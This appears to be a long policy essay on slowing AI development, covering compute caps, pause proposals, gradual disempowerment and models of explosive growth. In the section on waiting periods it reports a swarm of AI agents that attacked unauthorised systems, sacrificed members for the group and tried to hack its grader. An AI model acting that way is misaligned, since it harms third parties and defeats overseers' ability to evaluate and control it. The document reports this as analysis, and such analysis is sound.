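### Computing caps and the models of 2026

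Aguirre would enforce his line partly with hard caps on computing power of 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run one. The cap on running a model is roughly the peak output of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips. When he wrote, no known model had used 10²⁷ operations in training, so the caps left some room for growth.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some took far fewer, and the group includes models that advanced the frontier. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's strongest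 may have used more.

Aguirre's training cap would therefore have permitted most of the year's Claude models, each of which used at most a tenth of the allowance. A fixed cap also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, in two years 10²⁷ operations will achieve what would take 9 × 10²⁷ today. To stay equally strict, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year.

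A lower cap is harder to police because smaller training runs need fewer chips. The figures below assume a 100-day run on H100s operating at 40% of peak speed.

| Training operations | Chips needed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | about 290,000 | Aguirre's cap |
| 10²⁶ | about 29,000 | Most Claude models of 2026 used less |
| 10²⁵ | about 2,900 | The threshold for regulation that Anthropic has urged since June |

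Satellites and electricity bills would easily reveal 290,000 chips, but inspectors could miss 2,900. The forum post draws the same conclusion about international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

Anthropic's threshold, unlike Aguirre's cap, would let a developer that crossed it keep going, but with new legal duties. IT之家 reports that McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a single training run. He still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research, which is a reason to think Aguirre's limit on running AI would remain more effective than his limit on training it. Automated research requires many copies working at once, and a limit on a company's total use would restrain them even if each model had taken little computing power to train. Aguirre also proposes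 strict legal liability for anyone who builds the barred combination, however few chips they use.

### Services and defences

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a way to get very broad capability without a single powerful agent, which he called "comprehensive AI services" in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. A service does a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. One of the services develops new ones. If it can produce a service for any task people request, the collection is as general as any single mind could be, although no part of it has long-term goals of its own.

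In Drexler's design, improvement happens in the development process, where engineers can test each product before release. He expected AI to increasingly automate that process, so his design limits the form AI takes but not how fast it improves. AI services could improve one another fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Avoiding any explosion would require adding a limit on the pace of improvement.

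The main objection to Drexler's design is commercial. An agent that plans and acts on its own is often more useful than a set of services that someone has to direct, so companies that hand more decisions to AI tend to beat those that don't. The independent writer Gwern Branwen made this argument against tool-like AI in 2016, and it has largely held up in the market. Drexler's services are technically possible, but developers will keep joining them into agents unless a law or a large customer stops them.

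Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands mainly for defence. He wants people to accelerate technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters and early warning systems against pandemics, provably secure software, and tools that help the public judge what is true. He argues that a world with strong defences could tolerate more freedom, because fewer people would need a powerful state or company to protect them.

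But many of these tools can be used for both attack and defence. An AI system that finds holes in software for engineers to patch can also find them for attackers. And it's hard to name a defence that would hold against a hostile superintelligence. Buterin partly accepted this in a January 2025 follow-up, which suggested a "soft pause" as a last resort. Governments would build the ability to cut the world's industrial-scale computing by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. His plan begins with acceleration, but it may therefore end up needing control over chips. One version would use chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign a permit each week.

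### From a ban to a waiting period

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the broadest call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, signed it. The proposed ban had no end date and did not cover less capable AI.

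In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies made a more modest request by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that AI research might soon be automated and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

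Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet. The incident also casts some doubt on Drexler's design, because many separate systems behaved like one determined agent.

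Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study, but he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

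The call came a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that development should slow, Isaac reported in *The New York Times* article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026).

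By the end of November the proposals were more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law under which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until 60 to 90 days had passed. By Ord's mathematics, a firm minimum length for each cycle would rule out growth to infinity in finite time, though it could still permit dangerously fast growth.

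In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long this would delay AI progress. His model assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The second assumption is generous, since companies could otherwise release many models that each fall just short of "significantly" better. The rule would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These delays are small because researchers would keep working with the previous model while they waited. Anthropic's own experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. Its decision to postpone a large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous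 capabilities by two or three days.

These figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the measures being proposed in late 2026 would slow AI by months at most. Lifland supports the waiting period but also wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China.

### Why slower could be safer

Ord lists several dangers of rapid self-improvement. It would probably speed up work that creates risks more than work that reduces them, because safety research and public debate can't move as fast as automated engineering. Larger jumps between models would also deprive society of the chance to learn from AI that is capable enough to cause trouble but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Suppose users need nine months to discover a serious flaw in a model. If a new generation arrives once a year, engineers can fix the flaw before they build the next one.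 If one arrives every month, they will have built nine more generations on the flawed model by the time users discover the problem.

Faster progress also widens the gap between a leader and its rivals. If AI doubles in capability each year, a company three months ahead has AI about 19% more capable than its rivals'. If capability rises 100-fold each year, the same three months make its AI more than three times as capable, and the leader may be able to dominate everyone else.

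The other danger Ord describes depends less on speed. A single AI with bad aims could deliberately pass them on to every model it helps build. Going slowly would reduce this danger only if people used the time to inspect the work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the related point that having AI do the safety research helps, but how much time the automated researchers have still matters.

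The Hugging Face incident is some of the best evidence for stopping short of self-improving AI. It happened while the agents were still too weak to do much harm, and it helped change the policy of at least one leading company. If progress had been several times faster, the first such incident might have involved a swarm of agents that nobody could stop.

To reduce these dangers, Ord suggests options that range from careful monitoring to limits on monthly gains, enforced pauses at set levels of capability and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. All of them are based on the assumption that the danger comes from AI improving too quickly or without supervision.

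### Losing influence without an explosion

Jan Kulveit and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper. They argued that people could permanently lose control of their societies through incremental progress in AI, without an intelligence explosion or a rebellion by the machines. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

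The argument starts from why institutions serve people. People steer them on purpose by voting, buying, striking and going to court. Institutions also need people, since companies can't run without workers and governments can't run without officials, soldiers and taxpayers. That need gives people leverage when they try to steer institutions. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people's votes and protests will have less force.

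A company that replaces its staff, and later its managers, with AI can undercut one that doesn't, so competition forces even employers who dislike the change to follow. Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages. As wages shrink, they have less to spend, and companies increasingly serve other buyers. Human choices then have less and less influence on what the economy makes.

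Culture changes in a similar way. AI supplies a growing share of what people read and watch, and of the companions they talk to. Ideas and habits used to spread only if people repeated them, which was a weak check on the worst ones. AI can produce and test large numbers of variants and keep whatever holds people's attention, including material that exploits their weaknesses.

Governments have needed their citizens' money and cooperation. If taxes on wages provide half of a government's revenue, a general strike threatens half its budget. If they provide a twentieth and AI companies provide most of the rest, the same strike threatens very little. A government staffed by AI could be efficient and still have no reason to listen to its citizens. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd.

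These changes reinforce one another. Companies made rich by AI can pay for lobbying, and AI-made media can shape what voters want, which can make it harder for people to use the state to correct the economy. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the loss of influence could become irreversible before most people recognise it.

This argument is the hardest for supporters of restraint to answer, because a slowdown prolongs the process without changing its direction. A waiting period for AI research doesn't help an office worker whose employer adopts last year's model. Aguirre himself expects large job losses over several years even if nobody builds the AI he wants to ban. He suggests a basic income, payments to people whose data trains AI, public funds that own shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. Such measures would protect incomes, but a government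 that no longer needs its citizens could also stop the payments.

Gradual disempowerment weakens the case for merely slowing down, but Aguirre's ban would still offer some protection against it. The process Kulveit describes depends on AI that can outperform human experts across most of society, and the systems best suited to replacing a whole person are autonomous, general and highly capable. If companies could sell only tools that people have to direct, people would keep more of their bargaining power, which is a further reason to stop at tools.

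### When fear of the threshold changes its course

Others doubt that people would give up their influence so quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's scenario for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. Hardly anyone in the scenario resists as society slides towards disaster. In England, the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also thinks that the European Union might absorb the shock better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly.

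History is less reassuring than this suggests, since the Luddites lost. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit argues that this need will disappear. Both views can be right if people resist early, while they still have something to withhold.

Jedlička calls such early resistance a "social singularity", meaning a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. Sociologists have long known that a belief can make itself true. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Believing that the singularity is near could have the opposite effect, because people may act to prevent it.

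The reaction qualifies only if it goes beyond protest and becomes strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it. Jedlička describes several possible outcomes. The reaction might stop AI short of the threshold, or leaders might ignore the warnings and reach it anyway. A failed revolt might even leave the companies and governments it opposed stronger for decades.

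The autumn of 2026 fits part of this description. The heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace because of what they expected to happen, before any threshold had clearly been crossed. But the work had not slowed. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Fear can also speed up development, since a government that believes superintelligence is close and decisive has a strong motive to build it first. Jedlička gives no measure of how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so people may be able to identify one only after it has happened.

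### Verification, rivals and the cost of waiting

Companies that agree to slow down will want proof that their competitors have too. Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that each company would promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's figures. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its AI much more capable.

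Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how auditors might check that division. Each company would record every job on its chips, and auditors would separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. In their example, a slowdown cuts such research from 66% of computing power to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They admit that companies could cheat the basic version, but think that stricter audits could reduce the error to about 6%.

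Anthropic's disclosure about training weakens this method less than it weakens Aguirre's cap, because the method counts all the research a company does, however small each training run. It still can't find undeclared chips. Secrecy is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust METR, and a rival government probably wouldn't.

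Because states are rivals, the length of a slowdown is crucial. Amodei refuses to let authoritarian countries build the most powerful AI first, and hopes that an extra year or two would be enough to make it much safer. If he is right, the United States might be able to use part of its lead over China to work on safety. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe, which nobody has yet tried. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of mutual inspection. Many people doubt that any such restraint could last.

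Even if a slowdown worked, some people would die waiting for treatments that faster progress would have delivered in time. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI would eventually halve that number, each year of delay in getting there would mean about five million more deaths. The actual toll of a slowdown is probably lower, because trials and approvals hold treatments back anyway and doctors could keep using existing AI.

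On the same assumption, ten years of delay would lead to up to 50 million deaths. Human extinction would mean more than eight billion deaths, so reducing its probability by one percentage point would save over 80 million lives on average. Counting only people alive today, someone should accept a decade's delay if they think it would reduce the risk by one percentage point, but not if they think it would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

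Aguirre argues that waiting is safer because almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later. That is true of a short wait, but a thirty-year wait would exclude most people who are now old and many who are now ill. They would give up their own chance of treatment for a safety that mainly benefits people who outlive them.

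## The case that there is no stable middle, or that the best futures need superintelligence

Supporters of gradual progress and supporters of restraint both assume that a society can live for a long time with powerful AI without an intelligence explosion. Two separate claims count against their positions. The first is that transformative AI leads to such an explosion, so this middle state cannot last. The second is that the best futures require superintelligence, so a society that stayed in the middle would miss them. Either claim could be true without the other. An explosion might be unavoidable and bring nothing good, or ending ageing might require a superintelligence that takes people two centuries to build.

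### Two futures with nothing between

*The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (Michael Dickens, 2026) argues that there is no stable middle. It addresses farm animal campaigners, some of whom expect AI to perfect cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, but also expect today's farm lobbies to keep it off the market. Dickens considers only two futures plausible. Either AI progress slows down, because it reaches a natural limit or people decide to stop, or superintelligent AI fills the world with digital minds, self-replicating space probes and things that nobody has imagined yet. He sees no plausible future that has both transformative AI and factory farms.

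Dickens's reason is that AI able to do anything a person can do would speed up research and also outperform people at political campaigning and policy work, so politics would change along with technology. He accepts that nobody can foresee how, but he thinks that assuming governments will stay as they are is also a forecast, and a bad one.

Dickens also expects the change to come fast. He quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who imagined someone living in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiencing that time as five years. Railways appear in January of year four, and the Wright brothers fly that November. Dickens treats 500 years as the most that people would need to invent machines that build things molecule by molecule, so AI that worked 100 times as fast might need about five.

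That calculation divides the time needed for all research by 100, including the time for experiments. Dickens concedes that some kinds of progress can't happen in parallel, but adds that the AI would be smarter as well as faster. A reader posting as titotal objected that future technologies don't all arrive together. For example, our world would confuse someone from 1965, because immensely powerful computers fit in a pocket but nobody has travelled beyond the Moon.

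There is also more room between the two futures than Dickens suggests. AI could hit a natural limit after taking over half of all work. Progress would have slowed in that world, yet AI would have changed it as much as steam power changed ours. If his argument works, it rules out only the narrower case in which AI matches people at everything while jobs, laws and institutions stay the same. He thinks even AI no cleverer than a person in the top 1% would push unemployment close to 100%.

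### From more researchers to more factories

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a longer, quantitative argument. In early 2025, a given level of AI ability was becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the stock of chips for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends meant that the number of AI systems that could be run was growing about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The difference matters little while AI systems are poor researchers, but once they match human researchers, total research effort starts to grow nearly as fast as the number of AI systems.

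MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it fairly likely that AI would reach that point within a decade or two. Results since then make this forecast look less bold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists AI results that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch. These results come from fields where a computer can check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about research that needs a laboratory.

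The paper's cautious scenario for the period after parity assumes that training runs stop growing for lack of electricity and that AI does not set off a self-reinforcing cycle of software improvement. Better algorithms and more chips would still multiply AI research effort by five each year, or about ten million in a decade. The paper calculates that a century of progress in a decade would require a 600-fold rise, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. It raises that requirement to 10,000-fold in case experiments and equipment cause delays. The rise in the cautious scenario is still about a thousand times larger.

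| Step | Forethought's estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI research effort outgrows human effort | 25-fold a year against 4% | Trends in chips and algorithms continue |
| AI matches human researchers | Fairly likely within ten to twenty years | AI learns almost all the thinking that research involves |
| Research effort keeps growing afterwards | 5-fold to 25-fold a year | Software has a long way left to improve |
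| Technology explosion | A century's progress in under ten years, more likely than not | Extra thinking can largely make up for scarce experiments |
| Industrial explosion | No date | Robots can replace nearly all skilled manual workers and build more robots |

The cautious scenario contains no intelligence explosion. If Forethought is right about the other steps, technology could still advance by centuries in a decade because so many AIs would be doing research, much as Amodei expects. The argument therefore supports very fast change more strongly than it supports a runaway process.

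The argument's weakest step is from thinking to technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the worry about slow experiments partly by pointing out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine made none. That defends their forecast, but a cancer patient would gain little from a century of progress in mathematics. They also expect AI to reuse old data, simulate some experiments and design the rest much better, which would help the patient more.

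The industrial explosion depends on robots. In 2025, general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", but the authors think their price could fall as that of solar panels has. Since 1976, the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a price cut of about 27% for every doubling of capacity. On the same curve, a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost about $4,000 once production had grown a thousandfold. Factories could then build most of the parts for more factories. People would have to help make the first of these robots, so the authors expect a fairly gradual start.

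### When output buys more AI

Money could connect these steps into a loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others, as when better chips help people who write software. AI also raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that follows recent AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity in the mathematical sense within six years.

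Halperin also worked on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that today's feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. The two results are compatible because the estimate concerns AI that assists human researchers, while the simulation starts from AI that has replaced them in software research.

For AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, its feedback loops must add up to 1. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, AI improving its own algorithms supplies about 0.6 of that (1 × 6.5 × 0.09 = 0.585). The other 0.4 would have to come from spending, with more capable AI bringing in enough money to buy the chips and data that make it more capable again. Nobody knows whether it does, because economists would first have to estimate five more elasticities.

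The evidence on spending is mixed. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The loop can therefore run inside AI companies for some time before it runs through the whole economy. Local opposition can also interrupt it, and in the United States such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

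Other models also have feedback loops that produce explosive growth only in combination. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), gathering more data or building more machines produces only finite growth on its own. When each helps to fund the other, output becomes infinite in finite time.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration on its own. The chance is about 50% for software improvements, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. But the chip production loop would be the slowest, because building a chip factory takes years. If only that loop works, progress might accelerate over decades.

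The 50% estimate for software relies on past trends. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies that the feedback loop can overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this comparison the conventional test, but objects that automation would add a huge number of researchers all at once, and they couldn't do all of the work in parallel.

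### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad thinks this line of argument starts by putting the burden of proof in the wrong place. To show how strong its claims are, he uses a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A claim like this needs excellent evidence, and Thorstad gives four further reasons to expect growth to slow down.

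Ideas get harder to find, and using AIs as researchers wouldn't change that. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process, and physical limits rule out some approaches. Transistors, for example, are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

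His last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

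Work from 2025 and 2026 answers some of this. The models from Forethought and Davidson and colleagues already assume that ideas get harder to find. Chip-makers increased their research effort so much that they kept doubling the number of transistors even as that research became 18 times less productive, and AI could increase effort much more than they did. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

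Linear capability gains don't rule out accelerating progress either. The capability index that Cunningham and colleagues use rises by about the same number of points each time computing power doubles, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. Progress could still accelerate if each extra point multiplied research effort by about 1.15, because a steady rise in points would then produce exponential growth in effort.

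Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long high returns would last. Chalmers assumed that a more intelligent designer always produces proportionately better designs, and supported this with one comparison between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that a single example from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement.

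The same objection applies to newer and better data. Cunningham and colleagues report that an Anthropic model made better choices than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. These figures are good evidence that the feedback is getting stronger, but they cover only a year or two and a small range of ability. They can't show that returns will stay high until AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

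Progress in AI could be destabilizing without being a singularity. If AI went from human level to moderately above it in three years and then levelled off, that would not meet Thorstad's definition of a singularity, but it would still be too fast for most institutions.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked a narrower question, whether AI that can replace most workers would push economic growth above 30% a year. They examined three arguments for this and nine against. The three arguments in favour start from the fact that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI can do what workers do, companies can buy labour the way they buy machines.

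In the argument they find strongest, some of the growing output pays for research, and new ideas make everyone more productive at once. Growth then becomes hyperbolic if

λ/φ + β > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers increase by 1%, with technology held fixed. The ratio λ/φ measures how productive research is as ideas get harder to find, and is about 0.32 in American data. So β has to be more than 0.68. If a second identical factory produces as much as the first, β is 1.

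Growth could explode even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that chips with the computing power of a human brain cost about $15,000. If those chips could do an average American's job, an economy that reinvested 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If the true figure is ten times higher, the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced, at least until chips became cheaper.

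In their remaining argument, people can keep some tasks permanently. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks practically free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½. Output then rises 100-fold, compared with tenfold under Jones and Tonetti's formula for the same numbers. The whole difference comes from assuming that every displaced worker can move to the remaining tasks. A 100-fold rise requires growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, but only 12% if it takes forty.

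Erdil and Besiroglu then judged how likely each objection was to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Likelihood of blocking explosive growth | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | The rewards make lasting worldwide limits hard to keep |
| Shortages of land, energy or equipment | Unlikely | Land and energy leave room for about 100 times today's output |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | The last tasks are the most valuable, so growth would surge late |
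| AI that people can't trust to act as intended | Unlikely | It would have to keep AI out of a large share of tasks |
| Statistics that miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors in measuring output have been small |
| Research that is harder than expected | Very unlikely | AI workers could multiply without new ideas |
| A preference for human service | Very unlikely | It probably covers only 5–10% of tasks |
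| Earlier inventions that left growth unchanged | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | The economy is still far below them |

They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and they consider odds below 20% unreasonable. The nine objections could still combine to prevent such growth, but they tend to be right or wrong together, so adding up the small chance that each one prevents it would exaggerate the total risk.

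Under the same assumptions, even slow automation eventually makes growth surge. If AI takes over 1% of all tasks every year, output quadruples in the first fifty years, growing 2.8% a year. As automation goes from 90% to 95% of tasks, output quadruples in only five years, growing 32% a year. Decades of calm growth would therefore not be evidence that the calm will last. If people kept the final 5% of tasks, though, the surge would end there, with output at 400 times its original level.

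Evidence from 2026 weakens some of the verdicts. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that output would rise massively unless the elasticity was below about ⅓, which they considered implausible. Jones and Tonetti now prefer 0.3, and Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers implies 0.25. At 0.25, automating 90% of tasks raises output 22-fold instead of 100-fold. That would still mean growth of 36% a year over ten years, but only 17% a year over twenty. The 0.25 estimate comes from one industry, so it may not hold elsewhere.

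Their verdict on regulation relies partly on a doubtful precedent. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament repealed them. But England wanted to keep its machines from rivals while using them at home. A government that wants everyone to slow down faces a different problem, and might find allies in other countries.

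If their even odds are right, they still apply only to the economy, not to the intelligence of machines. Factories and ordinary AI workers could multiply at 30% a year without any AI system designing a better one. For the middle to be fully unstable, the software or chip loops would also have to sustain themselves. Forethought takes that possibility very seriously, but gives the fastest loop only a 50% chance of doing so.

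### What only superintelligence might give

The claim that the best futures need superintelligence is more about where growth ends up than about growth itself. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected tiny robots to repair the body from inside and connect the brain to computers. He also expected people to keep backup copies of their minds. In the last of his six epochs of history, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns much of the matter in the universe into something that can think.

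Bostrom gave a more careful account in *Deep Utopia* (2024), much of which is written as fictional lectures. He calls a civilisation technologically mature when its control over nature is close to the maximum possible. Such a civilisation could reverse ageing, run minds on computers and let people redesign their moods and characters. He assumes that it has also solved its political problems, and asks what would be left for people to do.

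Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of utopia. A post-scarcity utopia has plenty of everything, and in a post-work utopia machines do all the jobs. Both fit the second of the three standards. A post-instrumental utopia goes further, because nobody needs effort to get any result. For example, a pill could replace exercise. In a plastic utopia, people can reshape themselves as freely as their surroundings. The last two fit the third standard, and Bostrom doubts that ordinary ideas of a purposeful life would survive in them unchanged. He suggests that pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake and purposes that people set themselves could still make life very good.

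| Good | Standard | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Food and existing medicines for everyone | First | No |
| Goods so cheap that few people have to work | Second | Probably not, if machines can do most ordinary tasks |
| Treatments for most of today's diseases | Second | Probably not, though they might come later without it |
| An end to ageing | Third only | Unknown |
| Human minds that run on computers | Third only | Unknown |
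| Free choice of one's own moods and character | Third only | Unknown beyond what drugs and therapy can do |
| Life as a mind far greater than any human's | Third only | Yes, by definition if that mind is artificial |

Superintelligence is certainly necessary only for the last row. Anyone who accepts Vinge's argument that an endless life requires a growing mind would add immortality. The other posthuman goods usually require superintelligence only if they are to arrive soon. Dickens himself supposes that people could invent molecular machines within 500 years unaided, and Amodei based his forecasts on what human scientists would discover by 2100.

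Even superintelligence might not be enough to reach the best futures. Genewein and colleagues stress that it would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or upload a human brain. Giving up a safe middle for these goods therefore means accepting a risk for benefits that may be unattainable.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

Even if the best futures need superintelligence, that doesn't mean they need an intelligence explosion, because superintelligence could also arrive slowly. The steadily improving machines Sandberg describes eventually far surpass people without any feedback loop.

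Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Only the last depends on recursive self-improvement. By their standard, superintelligence should beat tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand copies of a human-level system, running at ten times human speed, would put in as many hours in one year as ten thousand experts do in ten, even if no copy were cleverer than a person. It is unclear whether near-identical copies could cooperate as well as a varied group of specialists. If they could, this sort of superintelligence would grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

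The closest thing to an answer comes from the argument that the middle is unstable. Dickens expects superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Even a superintelligence that people had built slowly would be the best AI researcher in history, so the intelligence explosion might come afterwards. This argument holds only if returns to AI research stay high at levels of ability that nobody has reached, and Thorstad's criticism is strongest on that point. Genewein and colleagues add a practical obstacle. A system that improves itself has to know which changes are improvements, and nobody has found a way to judge superhuman work as quickly as AI could produce it.

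People who are old today need fast progress and can't wait a century for superintelligence. That is another possible reason to want it sooner, but in Forethought's cautious scenario, more than three hundred years of progress happen in a decade without an intelligence explosion.

Rapid change brings its own risks, whatever causes it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of the last hundred years happening in ten, while people still think at their normal pace. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

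## Whether better technology is what a good society lacks

Most debate about AI and utopia concerns how soon better technology could arrive and how dangerous it would be. Gradualists, supporters of restraint and people who expect superintelligence largely agree that better technology is what would make life far better. Some critics disagree. If they are right, a society could build very capable AI and still leave most people's problems unsolved, or solve many of them without it.

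### Who owns the technology

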